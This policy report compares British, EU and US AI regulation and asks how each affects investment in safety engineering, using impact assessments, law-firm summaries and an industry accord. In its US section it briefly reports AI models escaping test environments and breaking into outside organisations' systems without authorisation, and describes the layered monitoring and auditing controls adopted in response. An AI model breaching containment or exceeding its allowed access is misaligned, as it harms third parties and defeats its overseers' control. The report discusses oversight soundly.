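# Does light-touch, principles-based AI regulation attract or deter investment in safety engineering?

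## Light-touch regulation, safety investment and the three regimes compared

Light-touch regulation imposes few duties on firms, or enforces them sparingly. Principles-based regulation states broad outcomes, such as safety or fairness, and leaves firms and regulators to work out how to reach them. Britain's regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is called both, because existing regulators follow five general principles and Parliament has passed no general AI statute. The European Union (EU) has a long and detailed law, the AI Act. The US federal government relies on executive orders and on voluntary agreements with the largest AI companies.

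Governments that compare these approaches usually ask which of them attracts AI investment, meaning data centres, start-ups and research offices. This report asks the narrower question of how they affect investment in safety engineering, which is the money and staff used to make AI systems safe, test them and prove that they are safe, whether inside or outside the company that builds them. A country can attract a lot of AI investment but very little safety investment, because a new data centre may add billions to the national figures without employing any safety engineers.

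Stricter rules could plausibly increase or reduce investment in safety. If the law requires little of a company that sells software for screening job applicants, the company saves on compliance and can spend the money on engineers to test the software for bias, or on salespeople. If the law requires a test, the company will buy one, though perhaps the cheapest that passes, unless it stops selling in that country. If it moves its operations to a place with less demanding rules, a practice that economists and lawyers call regulatory arbitrage, its safety staff may leave too. Reasoning alone does not show which of these effects is largest.

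AI laws mostly apply where a company sells or uses a system, but the engineers can work anywhere. A Californian developer with customers in Paris has to meet European requirements, and it can do so with its own staff in San Francisco or with a contractor in London. A law may therefore raise the world's spending on safety without any of that spending happening in the country that passed it, and a lightly regulated country may host work done to comply with another country's law. The claim that a regime "attracts" safety investment could mean either that total spending rises or that the spending happens there, and each claim needs its own evidence.

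### Light touch and principles are separate things

Much of the confusion between "light-touch" and "principles-based" regulation comes from financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2008) quotes a September 2007 speech to the European Parliament's economic committee that recommended "a 'light touch', principle-based regulation" for the financial sector, as though the two phrases named one policy. But "light touch" describes how much a regime demands and how hard the regulator presses firms to comply, while "principles-based" describes the form the demands take.

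Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is principles-based but not light-touch. It requires every employer to ensure the safety of its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable" and leaves the means to the employer. Breach is a crime, and in a prosecution the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. No checklist gives complete protection, so a cautious employer spends as much as it thinks a court would expect. The Act already applies to AI in the workplace.

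The EU's rule on chatbots, for example, is light-touch but not principles-based. A company must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. This duty leaves little to interpret, and a line of text on the screen is enough to meet it.

The law firm Gowling WLG argues that principles-based regulation "is not 'light-touch' regulation", because it often calls for more judgement and more investment in governance. Gowling has an interest in saying so because it sells that judgement, but the argument holds for at least the 1974 Act. A company facing a broad duty with real penalties may well spend more than one facing a precise duty.

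Whether principles-based regulation works depends on the relationship between regulator and firm. Black argued that a principles-based regime can be effective and durable but also vulnerable, and that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid the same problems. In Black's account, the remedy is trust, and some trust must exist before the regime can create more. If a regulator cannot rely on firms to interpret "safe" in good faith, or firms cannot rely on the regulator to respect an honest interpretation, the principle has little effect.

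After the crisis, Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, set out four ideal types. "Formal" regimes have principles in the rulebook, while "substantive" ones work by principles in practice, whatever the rulebook says. A "dyadic" regime involves only the regulator and the firm, while a "polycentric" one gives other parties a role in interpreting the principles. The polycentric type matters most for safety investment, because it creates paid work for auditors, testers and standards bodies when they help decide what counts as a safe system, even without a detailed statute. There may be no such work if the regulator and the firm decide this between themselves.

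### Four kinds of safety investment

Safety engineering investment covers activities that have different paymasters and are likely to respond to regulation in different ways.

Developers' own safety teams train models to behave as intended, build systems to monitor them, and test them before release. Each developer funds its team from revenue or investors' money, and decides how large the team is and how much attention managers give to its findings. Outsiders seldom see a reliable figure for what the team costs.

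Commercial AI assurance is the market for services and tools that measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system is trustworthy, such as audits, bias tests, certificates and monitoring software. The buyer may be the developer or an organisation that wants to use the system, such as a bank or hospital. In third-party assurance, the assessor neither built nor deploys the system. The company being assessed commonly pays the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing. Some of the demand for assurance is what economists call derived demand, meaning that companies buy an audit because a law, an insurer or a large customer requires one.

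Frontier evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Governments, charitable donors and AI companies each fund part of it. Evaluators need access to models as much as they need money, because they can do little with a model that the developer will not share.

The fourth kind is public research, most of which taxpayers fund through universities, institutes and standards bodies. One British example is the AI Standards Hub, a partnership of the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. It works on technical standards, which companies may later use to show that their systems are sound.

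A single law can raise one of these kinds of investment without changing the others. A rule that every hiring tool needs a certificate would create business for assurance firms but might add nothing to frontier evaluation. A grant programme would do the opposite. Totals for "AI safety spending", where they exist, can therefore hide a large change in what the money buys.

None of the three regimes requires a company to spend a set amount. A law or an agreement can call for an activity, such as a test, documentation or a team, and the cost follows from that. Comparing the regimes therefore means establishing what safety work each one requires of a company and who checks it.

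### Britain

Britain requires no safety work of AI developers as such. As the law firm CMS explains in *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, the country has no dedicated AI law in force and no single AI regulator. A government white paper of March 2023 set out five principles for existing regulators to apply:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
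- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy

The principles have no statutory force. The Conservative government that wrote them believed that a general AI statute would hold back innovation and slow the response to new technology. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the arrangement and, by spring 2026, had not formally proposed its promised law on the most powerful models.

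Older law still costs AI companies money. A bank that uses AI must follow financial rules on validating and governing its models. An employer that screens applicants with AI must comply with the Equality Act 2010, and a manufacturer may be liable for defects under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The rules for medical devices come closest to a compulsory safety check. A manufacturer must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 before it sells a device, and an outside "approved body" normally examines the evidence for devices above the lowest risk class. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, another law firm's survey from early 2026, reports that the medicines regulator has proposed moving some AI devices out of that lowest class. That change alone would probably lead to more third-party assurance than all five principles do now.

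Bird & Bird describes a change of emphasis between governments. The 2023 white paper envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, while Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan encourages them to promote AI innovation in their sectors. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has ruled out bespoke AI rules. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told firms that it will "not come after you every time something goes wrong" and will focus only on "egregious failures that are not dealt with". By early 2026 neither the FCA nor the energy regulator, Ofgem, had taken any enforcement action over AI. Their approach is both principles-based and light-touch, but the regulators could choose to enforce more strictly without any new law.

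Other regulators have been more active. The Competition and Markets Authority has opened five merger investigations into AI partnerships since December 2023, but these concerned market power rather than safety. The communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site in November 2025 for lacking mandatory age checks, and it opened an investigation into the Grok chatbot on the social network X. Ofcom's powers in those cases come from the Online Safety Act 2023, which has specific duties and fines, and not from the five principles.

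The most direct evidence of safety work under the British approach comes from voluntary audits. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, examined developers and providers of AI recruitment tools. Many monitored their tools for accuracy and bias, but some lacked adequate testing, and certain tools allowed discrimination by filtering candidates on protected characteristics. The regulator made about 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them. Persuasion can therefore produce improvements without an order. However, the companies had agreed to take part and knew the regulator had legal powers over them, so the audits are a poor guide to what firms do when left alone.

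British regulators also supply safety resources. The FCA offers early-stage firms data and computing power through its "supercharged sandbox", and lets firms test AI models in real conditions under its supervision. The medicines regulator runs a similar scheme, the AI Airlock, for medical AI. Such programmes make testing cheaper for firms, and the public bears part of the cost.

British law therefore adds no duty for developers of frontier models to evaluate them before release. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no regulatory powers, tests advanced models where developers give it access. Data protection, online safety and product liability law apply to these developers as they do to anyone else. CMS rates the regulatory risk for companies as medium because it expects regulators to enforce the rules but thinks they may do so inconsistently.

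### The European Union

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a short list of practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act requires only disclosure for others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most of the rest alone. Separate duties cover general-purpose models, which are large models that can perform many tasks and that other companies build on.

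The provider of a high-risk system has to do a good deal of engineering work. It must run a risk management process over the life of the system, govern the quality of its training data, keep logs, and write technical documentation. It must design the system so that people can oversee it, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system that covers all these tasks. The EU's July 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reaches the market before its date has to meet the requirements only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards.

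Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit, policing, migration, justice and critical infrastructure, the provider does this itself, without an outside inspector. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design, development and monitoring of the system match that documentation.

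Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception among stand-alone systems. Their providers may need an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU member state for this purpose. Whether they need one depends on harmonised standards. A product that follows one of these European technical standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A provider that applies such standards in full may assess itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* summary, a provider that does not, or cannot because the standards do not exist, must use a notified body. The summary follows the wording from before the Omnibus also amended this article, so some details of these routes may have changed.

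Notified bodies in biometrics therefore have an incentive to favour slow work on standards, which Orrick names as one cause of the EU's postponement. Until the standards arrive, providers must have a notified body check their systems. After that, they can use the standards to avoid the outside check.

AI in regulated products takes a third route, through the assessment that the law on that product already requires. For many medical devices, this includes a notified body. Outside assessment in the EU thus depends far more on older product law than on anything new in the AI Act. The compliance guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* says that a provider cannot produce the evidence during the assessment, and only finds out then whether it did the work. If that is right, most of the money goes to engineers and compliance staff in the years before the assessment, and a smaller share goes to the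 assessor.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. All providers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers may do the testing themselves, but signatories to a voluntary code of practice commit to using independent evaluators in many cases.

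The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the postponement does not cover these model duties. Headlines about the delay are therefore misleading for frontier safety work. A company that trains one of the largest models cannot wait until the end of 2027 to comply, as a maker of hiring tools can.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks the general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave it exclusive supervision over systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, carry out inspections, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. If it establishes a breach, it can also recover the costs of its investigation from the company.

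One new prohibition works almost like a safety engineering duty. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick notes that the ban covers both tools built for that purpose and systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible because the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore has to build and test filters or risk the heaviest fines in the Act.

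### The United States

No federal statute in the United States requires AI developers to test their models for safety. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order in January 2025 and has since issued several of his own. The one most relevant to frontier evaluation, issued on 2 June 2026, is the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). It directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can show the government new models before release, up to 30 days before other partners receive them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Participation is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that the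 order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

The main federal instrument on developers' safety work is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, so the term does not limit the Accord to future systems.

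The Accord followed a run of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

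1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
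4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies committed less firmly to a date for the board committee, which they "will aim to have" meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

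The Accord creates no regulatory requirements and carries no penalties, including for companies that miss these dates. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as "deliberately light-touch". The Accord leaves open a later move to "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

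The terms on auditing are also thin. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may end up setting the criteria that their own auditors apply. A safety team also does not help much if executives ignore it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord addresses that problem through the board committee in the fourth layer, which has the weakest deadline of any part of the agreement.

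Even so, the Accord calls for every signatory to have an outside auditor, whereas the AI Act lets frontier developers test their own models and most high-risk providers assess themselves. On paper, the voluntary Accord therefore directs more money to third-party assurance than the binding Act does. But the EU can impose fines, and the prospect of a fine may do more than an auditor with a vague brief to make a company's internal tests thorough. If the six companies hire serious auditors and give them real access, the case for binding rules weakens somewhat. The first evidence of whether they do will come after 31 December.

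In the United States, AI law comes from state legislatures as well as executive action. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and the law requires no outside audit. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) summarises an executive order from the same month that directs several agencies to take action to displace such laws. The order does not by itself repeal a state statute. A large frontier developer in San Francisco therefore has a legal duty to California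 to publish its safety plans, but only a moral duty to the White House to have them audited.

The table compares the three regimes in December 2026.

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Five non-statutory principles; existing sector law | AI Act, a binding statute | White House Accord and executive orders; state laws in California and New York |
| Safety work for frontier developers | None specific to AI | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Under the Accord, a safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and internal standards by 31 January 2027; in California, a public safety framework and incident reports |
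| Safety work for other AI companies | Whatever sector law demands, as for medical devices or banking | Disclosure duties now; full high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | No general federal AI duty; existing sector and state law |
| Who checks | Sector regulators; AISI, where developers give it access | The AI Office for general-purpose models; the provider itself for most high-risk systems; notified bodies for some biometrics and many regulated products | An auditor that the company hires and a committee of its board; state authorities under state law |
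| Penalty for failure | Those in existing law only | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to 3% for most other breaches | None under the Accord; up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Safety spending most directly affected | Frontier evaluation and public research, at public expense | Developers' own teams; some commercial assurance | Developers' own teams and outside auditors, if the signatories keep their word |

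## The case that light rules attract safety work

The British government set out the case for light rules when it published its AI white paper in March 2023. The accompanying *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2023) predicted that a clear and proportionate regime would "attract investment and encourage responsible innovation". Industry stakeholders had told the government's consultants that investment would go to the country with the most "pro-innovation approach", by which they meant low compliance costs and few prohibitions. Officials also thought burdensome rules elsewhere might help Britain compete.

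Developers present the same argument as a warning. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that attacks the argument. Google complained to the same officials that policymakers were "often ignoring the costs that misguided regulation can have on innovation". In a British consultation the next month, OpenAI said, "Talent will concentrate where AI development and model training take place."

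In a 2022 survey that the British government cited, 51% of European start-ups worried that the draft AI Act would slow AI innovation, and 15% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU.

These statements concern AI investment in general. They support a claim about safety only if low compliance costs bring developers to a country, the developers bring safety teams with them, and broad principles leave those teams free to work on the risks they find. That freedom is appealing because good safety engineers are scarce, and documenting harmless systems takes time they could spend testing dangerous ones. The people who built a model also know more about how it might fail than legislators who wrote a list of duties years earlier.

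### What the British government calculated

The government compared the effects of three options over ten years with those of doing nothing. Under the first, existing regulators would follow advisory principles. The second added a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, and a central team to coordinate the regulators. The third copied the EU's draft AI Act, with a new central regulator and compulsory requirements for businesses.

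| Ten-year value, £ million (2019 prices) | Advisory principles | Duty on regulators | Central regulator with EU-style duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses' compliance costs | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
| Profit lost through bans and closures | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Time spent reading the rules | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Cost of regulators | 45.0 | 131.6 | 385.3 |
| Benefits with a money value | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
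| Net value | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |

All three options have worse totals than doing nothing, and the government preferred the second although it cost twice as much as the first. Officials were therefore relying on benefits that the totals leave out. Britain eventually launched the principles without the legal duty, so its current regime is closest to the cheapest option.

The £7 billion gap comes almost entirely from compliance costs, which depend on a few assumptions. Officials used a study for the European Commission to put the cost of compliance at £36,981 for each high-risk system under the EU-style option. For both lighter options they assumed 10% of that, or £3,698. They also assumed that half of AI businesses would act on advisory principles, while all would obey a statute. For the far larger group of businesses that use AI without selling it, they assumed 5% would act on the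 principles and 40% on the statute. Together, these assumptions make the statute 20 times as expensive for AI businesses and 80 times as expensive for AI users.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology marked the 10% figure and both sets of participation rates red in its own table of confidence ratings, commenting "No evidence to support this estimate". Voluntary principles almost certainly cost businesses less than a statute, but nobody had measured how much less.

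In the government's worked example for 2023, the EU-style option cost businesses £561.6 million in a year, but £512.8 million of that fell on AI users. The remaining £48.8 million, spread over 3,388 AI businesses, comes to about £14,400 each. At the labour rate officials used, this would pay for roughly ten weeks of one engineer's time, which seems too little to make many companies move to another country.

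Some companies would pay much more than the average. Frontier Economics, the consultancy behind much of the government's modelling, estimated the yearly cost at £67,812 for a small firm with two high-risk products and £282,517 for a large firm with ten (*Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, 2023). For a small start-up, the lower figure is about the cost of one more engineer. The government assumed that only about 8% of businesses would have high-risk systems, but a third of the firms in one survey thought they might. Using that share roughly tripled the estimated compliance costs.

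The first step of the argument is therefore most plausible for small companies with high-risk products, but they probably have few safety staff to bring. A frontier developer has a large safety team, but costs of this size would hardly affect its choice of country. The officials' figures also leave out the cost of frontier evaluation, because they are based on the Commission's April 2021 draft, which predates the duties on general-purpose models.

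The calculation probably also overstates the extra burden of a British statute. It counts the full cost for every British AI business, although those that sell in the EU would have to meet similar duties anyway. In a survey of 250 firms in the sector, exports made up 40% of revenue, though not all of these exports went to the EU.

### Benefits without a price, and safety work counted as a cost

The government left the benefit of clearer rules out of its monetary totals but gave a rough idea of its size. If a better framework closed a tenth to a fifth of the gap between the government's central and optimistic forecasts, British businesses would spend £2 billion to £4 billion more on AI each year by 2025. Extra spending is not the same as a net benefit, but even a small part of that sum would exceed the ten-year cost of the advisory option.

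However, clarity does not obviously favour the lightest regime. Officials rated the gain in clarity as low under advisory principles and medium under the other two options. They rated the reduction in harm as low, medium and high respectively for the three options. They left both benefits out of the totals. Pricing them would have narrowed the gap between the advisory and EU-style options, though nobody can say by how much.

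A more basic problem with using these figures in a debate about safety is that the government's table counts some spending on safety engineering as a loss. The compliance costs of the EU-style option include the testing and human oversight that the draft Act required, such as the cost of hiring someone to find out whether a system fails.

The government estimates that businesses would spend £107.4 million over ten years to follow advisory principles, compared with £6,664 million under the EU-style option. If just 2% of the larger sum bought genuine safety work, it would exceed all the spending under the principles. Supporters of light rules can reply that companies might voluntarily put some of what they save into safety, but most of the savings would go to businesses that only use AI, and the government did not estimate how any business would use the money.

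It made no estimate for AI assurance either. Officials acknowledged that new regulation can speed the growth of assurance, just as legal requirements helped create markets for auditing and cyber security. They cited an official forecast that AI assurance could one day match Britain's cyber security industry. But they had no evidence on how the three options would differ, so they assumed the same small benefit under each. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether light rules lead to more third-party assurance or less.

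### Investors and uncertainty

New rules might also deter investment while investors wait to see what the rules will mean. Frontier Economics modelled this effect with an index of economic policy uncertainty, which researchers compile from newspaper articles. The British index rose by 0.19 points in May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. The consultancy assumed that a central AI regulator would cause the same rise, and that new AI duties enforced by existing regulators would cause about half that rise.

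It then used a result from a study of Spanish companies, in which a one-point rise in the index cut small and medium-sized firms' investment rate by 4.7 percentage points. A 0.19-point rise would therefore lower the rate by about 0.9 percentage points, from a starting level between 13% and 16%. Existing regulators would lower it by about 0.5 percentage points. Both effects would last two years.

This effect is small and temporary. The Brexit referendum moved the same index by 2.57 points, more than thirteen times as much. The comparison also concerns who regulates, not how strictly they do it, and the halving rests on a few interviewees' belief that sector regulators would explain the rules better. The model leaves out large companies, including those with the largest safety teams, because the Spanish study found no significant effect on them.

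The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology concluded that lighter rules than in other countries could raise returns and attract foreign investment, but that investors might also see any new framework as a burden. It expected skills, research, institutions and customers to matter whatever the rules were. It did not forecast a large effect in either direction, which fits poorly with its claim elsewhere in the same document that investment would go to the lightest regime.

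The evidence officials gathered from companies also suggested that clear rules mattered more to them than light ones. In interviews, AI businesses said that uncertainty about regulation, rather than regulation itself, was a barrier to growth. Officials listed "insufficient rules for robust and accurate testing" among the reasons British firms were slow to adopt AI. A company with that complaint wants to be told what counts as an adequate test, which broad principles do not specify.

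### Whether companies can escape by moving

Regulatory arbitrage works best against rules that depend on where a company operates. A factory can avoid a local emissions limit by moving across the border and still sell to the same customers. The AI Act, however, applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they built it. It also covers providers and users outside the EU when the system's output is used in the EU. The Commission's 2021 proposal already had this reach, as Frontier Economics noted.

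Britain likewise designed its framework to cover AI systems used or sold in the country, wherever developers made them. Under either regime, a company gains little by moving its engineers if its sales stay the same.

Arbitrage is more realistic where the law applies to the development work itself. OpenAI's remark about talent came from a consultation on AI and copyright, and copyright law can depend on where a developer copies the works it trains on, so moving the training could change which law applies. Moving development would not remove a duty to test a hiring tool before selling it in France.

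Many of the companies that Frontier Economics interviewed expected to follow the strictest major regime everywhere, because making separate versions of a product for each country would be costly and complicated. But the government thought the AI Act was too expensive to become a global standard. Frontier spoke to only seven AI businesses individually and seven more in a workshop, so neither view has strong support. If the interviewees were right, strict European rules would raise the standard of testing for British customers too.

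A company can still escape the Act by giving up its European customers. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive had warned the company might leave the EU if the rules proved too onerous, but OpenAI stayed. Likewise, the 15% of start-ups were only considering leaving or stopping AI work. In a British survey by Tech Nation, an organisation that supports technology companies, 43% of founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, which the organisation blamed on shortages of growth capital and specialist talent. The two surveys asked different questions, but companies also consider leaving lightly regulated countries.

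Products that companies have withdrawn or delayed provide better evidence. Meta shut down facial recognition on Facebook in November 2021, citing growing social concerns and unclear rules from regulators, and IBM stopped offering its own facial recognition software for certain uses. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology presented both as missed opportunities for responsible innovation. However, Meta complained about unclear rules, which a principles-based regime may not fix. Withdrawing a risky product can also be a safety decision, so these withdrawals do not prove that safety suffered.

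China provides a clearer case of delay. The search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment. Abiri notes that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once developers had standard documents to file, and that 346 generative AI services had registered by March 2025. The rule significantly delayed an early applicant but did not stop companies from releasing models.

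### The reply in "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri's article is about national security and the race between the United States and China, but it also addresses the argument over investment. Defenders of light rules say that regulation diverts money from innovation, delays products and drives away talent and capital. Abiri calls this the "low drag assumption", the belief that removing rules would noticeably speed up development, and replies that how a rule is designed matters far more than whether it exists.

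Abiri follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford on capital and talent. Bradford accepts that digital regulation costs companies money, especially small ones, but she attributes most of Europe's technology gap to other causes, including fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If she is right, a European country that copied British AI policy would still lack much of what attracts developers.

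Some of the other evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut its clearance time by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own. Good governance can therefore save time, but these savings came from a company's internal programme, not a legal duty. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth. Because the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, it is weak evidence about AI.

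The article's main financial example is the FCA's original sandbox, which dates from 2015 and covers financial products in general. Participating firms raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. Abiri rightly treats this as a success for regulation, but it also fits the case for light rules, because a British regulator achieved it by working closely with companies, much as supporters of principles-based regulation recommend for AI.

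Abiri concedes that badly designed rules burden companies. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks carried a disproportionate share. A defender of light rules could accept nearly all of Abiri's argument and still doubt that the AI Act is well designed.

### From developers to safety work

Even if light rules attract developers, those developers could keep their safety researchers elsewhere. Where a country already has safety teams, its rules may not be the reason. Google DeepMind does safety research in London, but the company started there in 2010, long before Britain had an AI policy.

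The British government did not plan to check this step. Its proposed measures of success included investment in small AI companies, the share of businesses using AI, public attitudes and Britain's place in an international ranking. The government also hoped to track how many people AI had harmed. None of these measures covered safety staffing or spending on tests.

Some evidence supports the last step in the argument, that flexible principles lead companies to spend their money better. Companies told Frontier Economics that they would use their research and development budgets to cover some or all of the compliance costs they could not pass on to customers. A poorly targeted requirement could therefore reduce safety research at companies that fund it from the same budget. Interviewees also thought that a central regulator's transparency rules would become a "tick-box" exercise, and that sector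 regulators would be better at identifying which systems carry real risk.

However, when the consultancy modelled a sectoral regime with minimum duties for every AI firm, total compliance costs were higher than under a central regulator. The cost per firm was low, but far more firms had to pay it. In both versions, bans on certain systems reduced AI companies' revenue more than testing and documentation did. A government that wants to keep developers and still have them test their products could therefore focus on narrowing its bans and its list of high-risk uses.

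Supporters of flexible rules also argue that such rules can be updated quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology observed that ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and thought the text would be very hard to change by 2023. EU legislators did change it, and the final Act includes duties on general-purpose models. Britain could have revised its principles faster, but developers would still have had no new legal duty.

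The case is weakest where companies are free to ignore the rules. Companies that Frontier Economics consulted said that only businesses that already had suitable processes would follow a voluntary code. The consultancy therefore assumed that such a code would add no cost, which also implies no new safety work. The government assumed that half of all AI businesses would take extra steps in response to its advisory principles, partly because regulators would examine AI more closely under existing law. But it accepted that a supplier might act against the fairness principle without breaking any law, and that regulators could not then force it to change. Where no existing law applies, the principles let companies that already want to invest in safety do so freely, but put little pressure on the rest.

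## The case that binding and specific duties attract safety work

The argument for binding duties concerns companies that would not pay for safety work voluntarily. It starts from the premise that buyers have trouble telling a safe system from an unsafe one.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that read X-rays. One costs £100,000. The other costs £120,000 because its maker spent more on testing it with different scanners and patient groups. The hospital would pay up to £30,000 extra for a program it knew to be safer, but both makers promise safety and the hospital has no way to check. It buys the cheaper program, and the other maker learns that it won't earn back what it spends on extra testing.

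The careful maker could hire an outside assessor to back up its claims, but the hospital may not know which assessors are strict, and the other maker can look for an easy one. If the law makes both programs pass the same test, testing no longer puts the careful maker at a disadvantage. Testing firms and makers of safety tools also gain predictable demand, because every seller has to pay for the test even if its buyers never ask for one (the derived-demand argument for regulation).

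Buyers may underpay for safety even when they understand the risk. If a company's AI agent breaks into a stranger's network, the stranger bears much of the loss, so neither the company nor the developer has enough reason to pay for prevention. A legal duty might fix that, as might liability for the damage, but publishing test results would not. Competition between developers weakens the incentive further. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) notes that safety work is slow and expensive, and that each company gains by building faster than its rivals.

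However, buyers who cannot judge a product may refuse to buy it. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) cites a report in *The Economist* that slow adoption of AI was largely due to worries about data security, bias and false answers. Developers who lose sales for these reasons have a commercial motive to pay for assurance even if no law requires it. A mandate adds most where buyers worry too little, or where the harm falls on somebody else.

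### A guaranteed customer and a clear rule

Supporters of legislation often conflate two claims. One is that a mandate creates demand, because companies have to buy tests they would otherwise skip. The other is that clear rules, even lenient ones, lower the risk for investors by helping them judge which products will sell.

How clear a rule is and how much safety work it creates are separate matters. If a government credibly promised never to regulate AI, an auditing start-up would have complete regulatory certainty but gain no new customers. The EU's chatbot rule is clear but creates almost no work for engineers, while Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act can make employers spend heavily without specifying what they must buy. So the AI businesses that told Frontier Economics that uncertainty held them back were not asking for heavier duties, and light but precise rules might have satisfied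 them.

A mandate also creates demand only if companies expect it to take effect on time. A start-up that built compliance tools for the AI Act's original August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems has to wait more than a year longer for most of its customers.

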